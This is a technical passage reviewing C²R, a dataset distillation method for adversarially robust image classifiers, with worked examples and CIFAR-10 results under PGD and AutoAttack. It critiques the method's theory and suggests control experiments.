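The margin m is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, under the worst permitted attack. The network classifies the picture robustly if the margin is above zero. C²R turns the margin into a penalty, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for margins of 1 or more and grows as the margin falls below 1.

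For example, suppose a linear classifier labels two-pixel images, and the correct class leads by 3x₁ − 2x₂. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 will lower x₁ and raise x₂, which reduces the lead by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5.

| Picture (x₁, x₂) | Lead when clean | Robust margin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0 |

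The classifier gets all three pictures right when they are clean but loses the first under attack. C²R would work on that picture first.

For a deep network, C²R estimates the margin with an attack. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of original pictures and attack each one.
2. Compute the penalties and sort the pictures from highest to lowest.
3. Working through them in that order, draw synthetic pictures with the same labels and attack those too.
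4. Update the synthetic pictures and the network to lower a combined loss.

To save time, the attack starts from the perturbation it last found for the same image. If that perturbation no longer works as well, the program computes a single gradient and tries two or three step sizes. With this shortcut, distillation ran 1.4 times as fast as with ordinary PGD and lost only about 0.2 points of average robust accuracy.

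The combined loss has an ordinary classification term and a contrastive term, which replaces ROME's comparison of averages. For each picture i, the contrastive term is

−(1/|P|) Σ over a in P of log[ exp(s_ia/τ) / Σ over b in A of exp(s_ib/τ) ]

P contains the picture's attacked version and the other pictures of its class, A contains those and pictures from other classes, s measures the similarity of two representations, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to its attacked version. The loss is about 0.02 if the only picture from another class has a similarity of 0.5 to the original picture, and about 0.31 if that similarity is 0.8. The term therefore most strongly separates a picture from the pictures of other classes that are most similar to it.

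At 10 images per class on CIFAR-10, sorting by penalty raised average robust accuracy from 24.81% to 26.73%, and the two changes together raised it to 28.41%. By contrast, Dong and colleagues found that the images hardest to learn in adversarial training add almost nothing to robustness.

The theory behind the sorting is weaker than these results. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that the smallest margin in the dataset determines robust error, but robust accuracy depends on how many margins are above zero. Raising the smallest margin from −5 to −4, for example, does not change robust accuracy. They also have not yet measured whether C²R enlarges the smallest margins. An attack can only overestimate the true margin, so a picture on which the attack fails will look safer than it is.

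### From PGD to AutoAttack

The main results for C²R use PGD and similar attacks at 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius. Results for AutoAttack and larger radii appear only in an appendix. The table combines the main and appendix results for CIFAR-10 and adds IDM, from Wu, Du and colleagues. Li, Ma and colleagues followed that group's test protocol and used the same network, but left IDM out of their own comparison.

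| Images per class | Method | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ROME | 33.25% | 20.21% | 19.37% | 12.24% |
| 1 | C²R | 35.04% | 23.84% | 21.20% | 13.36% |
| 1 | IDM | 46.14% | 21.55% | 20.82% | 6.98% |
| 10 | ROME | 47.94% | 24.01% | 16.10% | 2.03% |
| 10 | C²R | 48.31% | 29.12% | 18.95% | 2.31% |
| 10 | IDM | 58.84% | 23.34% | 22.63% | 5.38% |
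| 50 | ROME | 60.21% | 20.90% | 18.99% | 3.10% |
| 50 | C²R | 64.73% | 27.04% | 22.49% | 3.56% |
| 50 | IDM | 67.82% | 22.47% | 21.92% | 3.57% |

Under PGD, C²R beats ROME by 3.6 to 6.1 points, and its accuracy is two points higher with 10 images per class than with 50. Li, Ma and colleagues explain that a denser set of synthetic images has more overlapping regions near the boundaries between classes, where a perturbation that works on one image carries over more easily to its neighbours. But under AutoAttack, accuracy is 3.5 points higher with 50 images per class than with 10. The explanation may therefore account for a difference that exists only under PGD, the weaker attack.

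At 10 images per class, C²R's accuracy is also ten points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while IDM's is less than one point lower. Some of C²R's apparent robustness is probably gradient masking, or at least resistance to a PGD attack with only ten steps. Under AutoAttack, IDM is almost four points more accurate than C²R, and its clean accuracy is more than ten points higher, yet its drop rate is slightly worse (61.5% against 60.8%).

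With 50 images per class, C²R and IDM are almost level under AutoAttack, and IDM keeps a three-point lead in clean accuracy. C²R has a clear advantage only with one image per class at 4/255. ROME does worse than D4M under AutoAttack at 2/255 with both 10 and 50 images per class, although D4M, like IDM, was not designed for robustness.

Almost no accuracy remains at the usual radius of 8/255. With 50 images per class, C²R was 2.58% accurate under PGD and 0.10% under a variant of PGD with momentum. C²R may work better against common corruptions. In a separate test with 10 images per class, it was 52.6% accurate on noisy images and 42.2% on blurred ones, about three points higher on both than a distillation method designed for shifts in the data.

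### Careful design or less to lose?

At 2/255, training on 500 images from C²R gave robust accuracy ten points higher than training on all 50,000 original images. Lower clean accuracy can explain a low drop rate, because the network has less accuracy to lose, but it can't explain higher robust accuracy, because it only lowers the maximum accuracy the network could keep under attack. Something about training on these sets therefore makes networks more robust to very small perturbations.

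Networks trained on a few hundred images may be more robust because the images teach them the strong patterns in the data and leave out many of the non-robust features. Liu and Du cite evidence that distilled data mostly capture the early part of training, and that the resulting networks resemble ones whose training on real data was stopped early. The robustness objectives are probably not the main reason, because IDM gives nearly the same result without one. Ordinary networks also differ in robustness. The simple network trained on all of CIFAR-10 had 84% clean accuracy and 12.44% accuracy under attack at 2/255. The ResNet-18 in the tests of the three-level method had higher clean accuracy but only about half as much accuracy under attack.

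The results also do not show that the number of images is unimportant. Every distilled set is made from all 50,000 original images, which still had to be collected. The three-level method gave much more robustness with 50,000 optimised images than with 5,000. Adversarial training on the 50,000 originals also still works at 8/255, where C²R has almost no robustness left.

Two controls would help show whether the robustness comes from the design of the distilled images or from the small size of the set. The first is to train a network on 500 random real photographs, 50 from each class. If training on the distilled images gave clearly better robustness, that would be evidence that their design matters. The second is to train a network on the full dataset but stop when its clean accuracy reaches about 65%. If it also kept around 22% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, an engineer could get the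 same robustness by stopping training early instead of distilling images.
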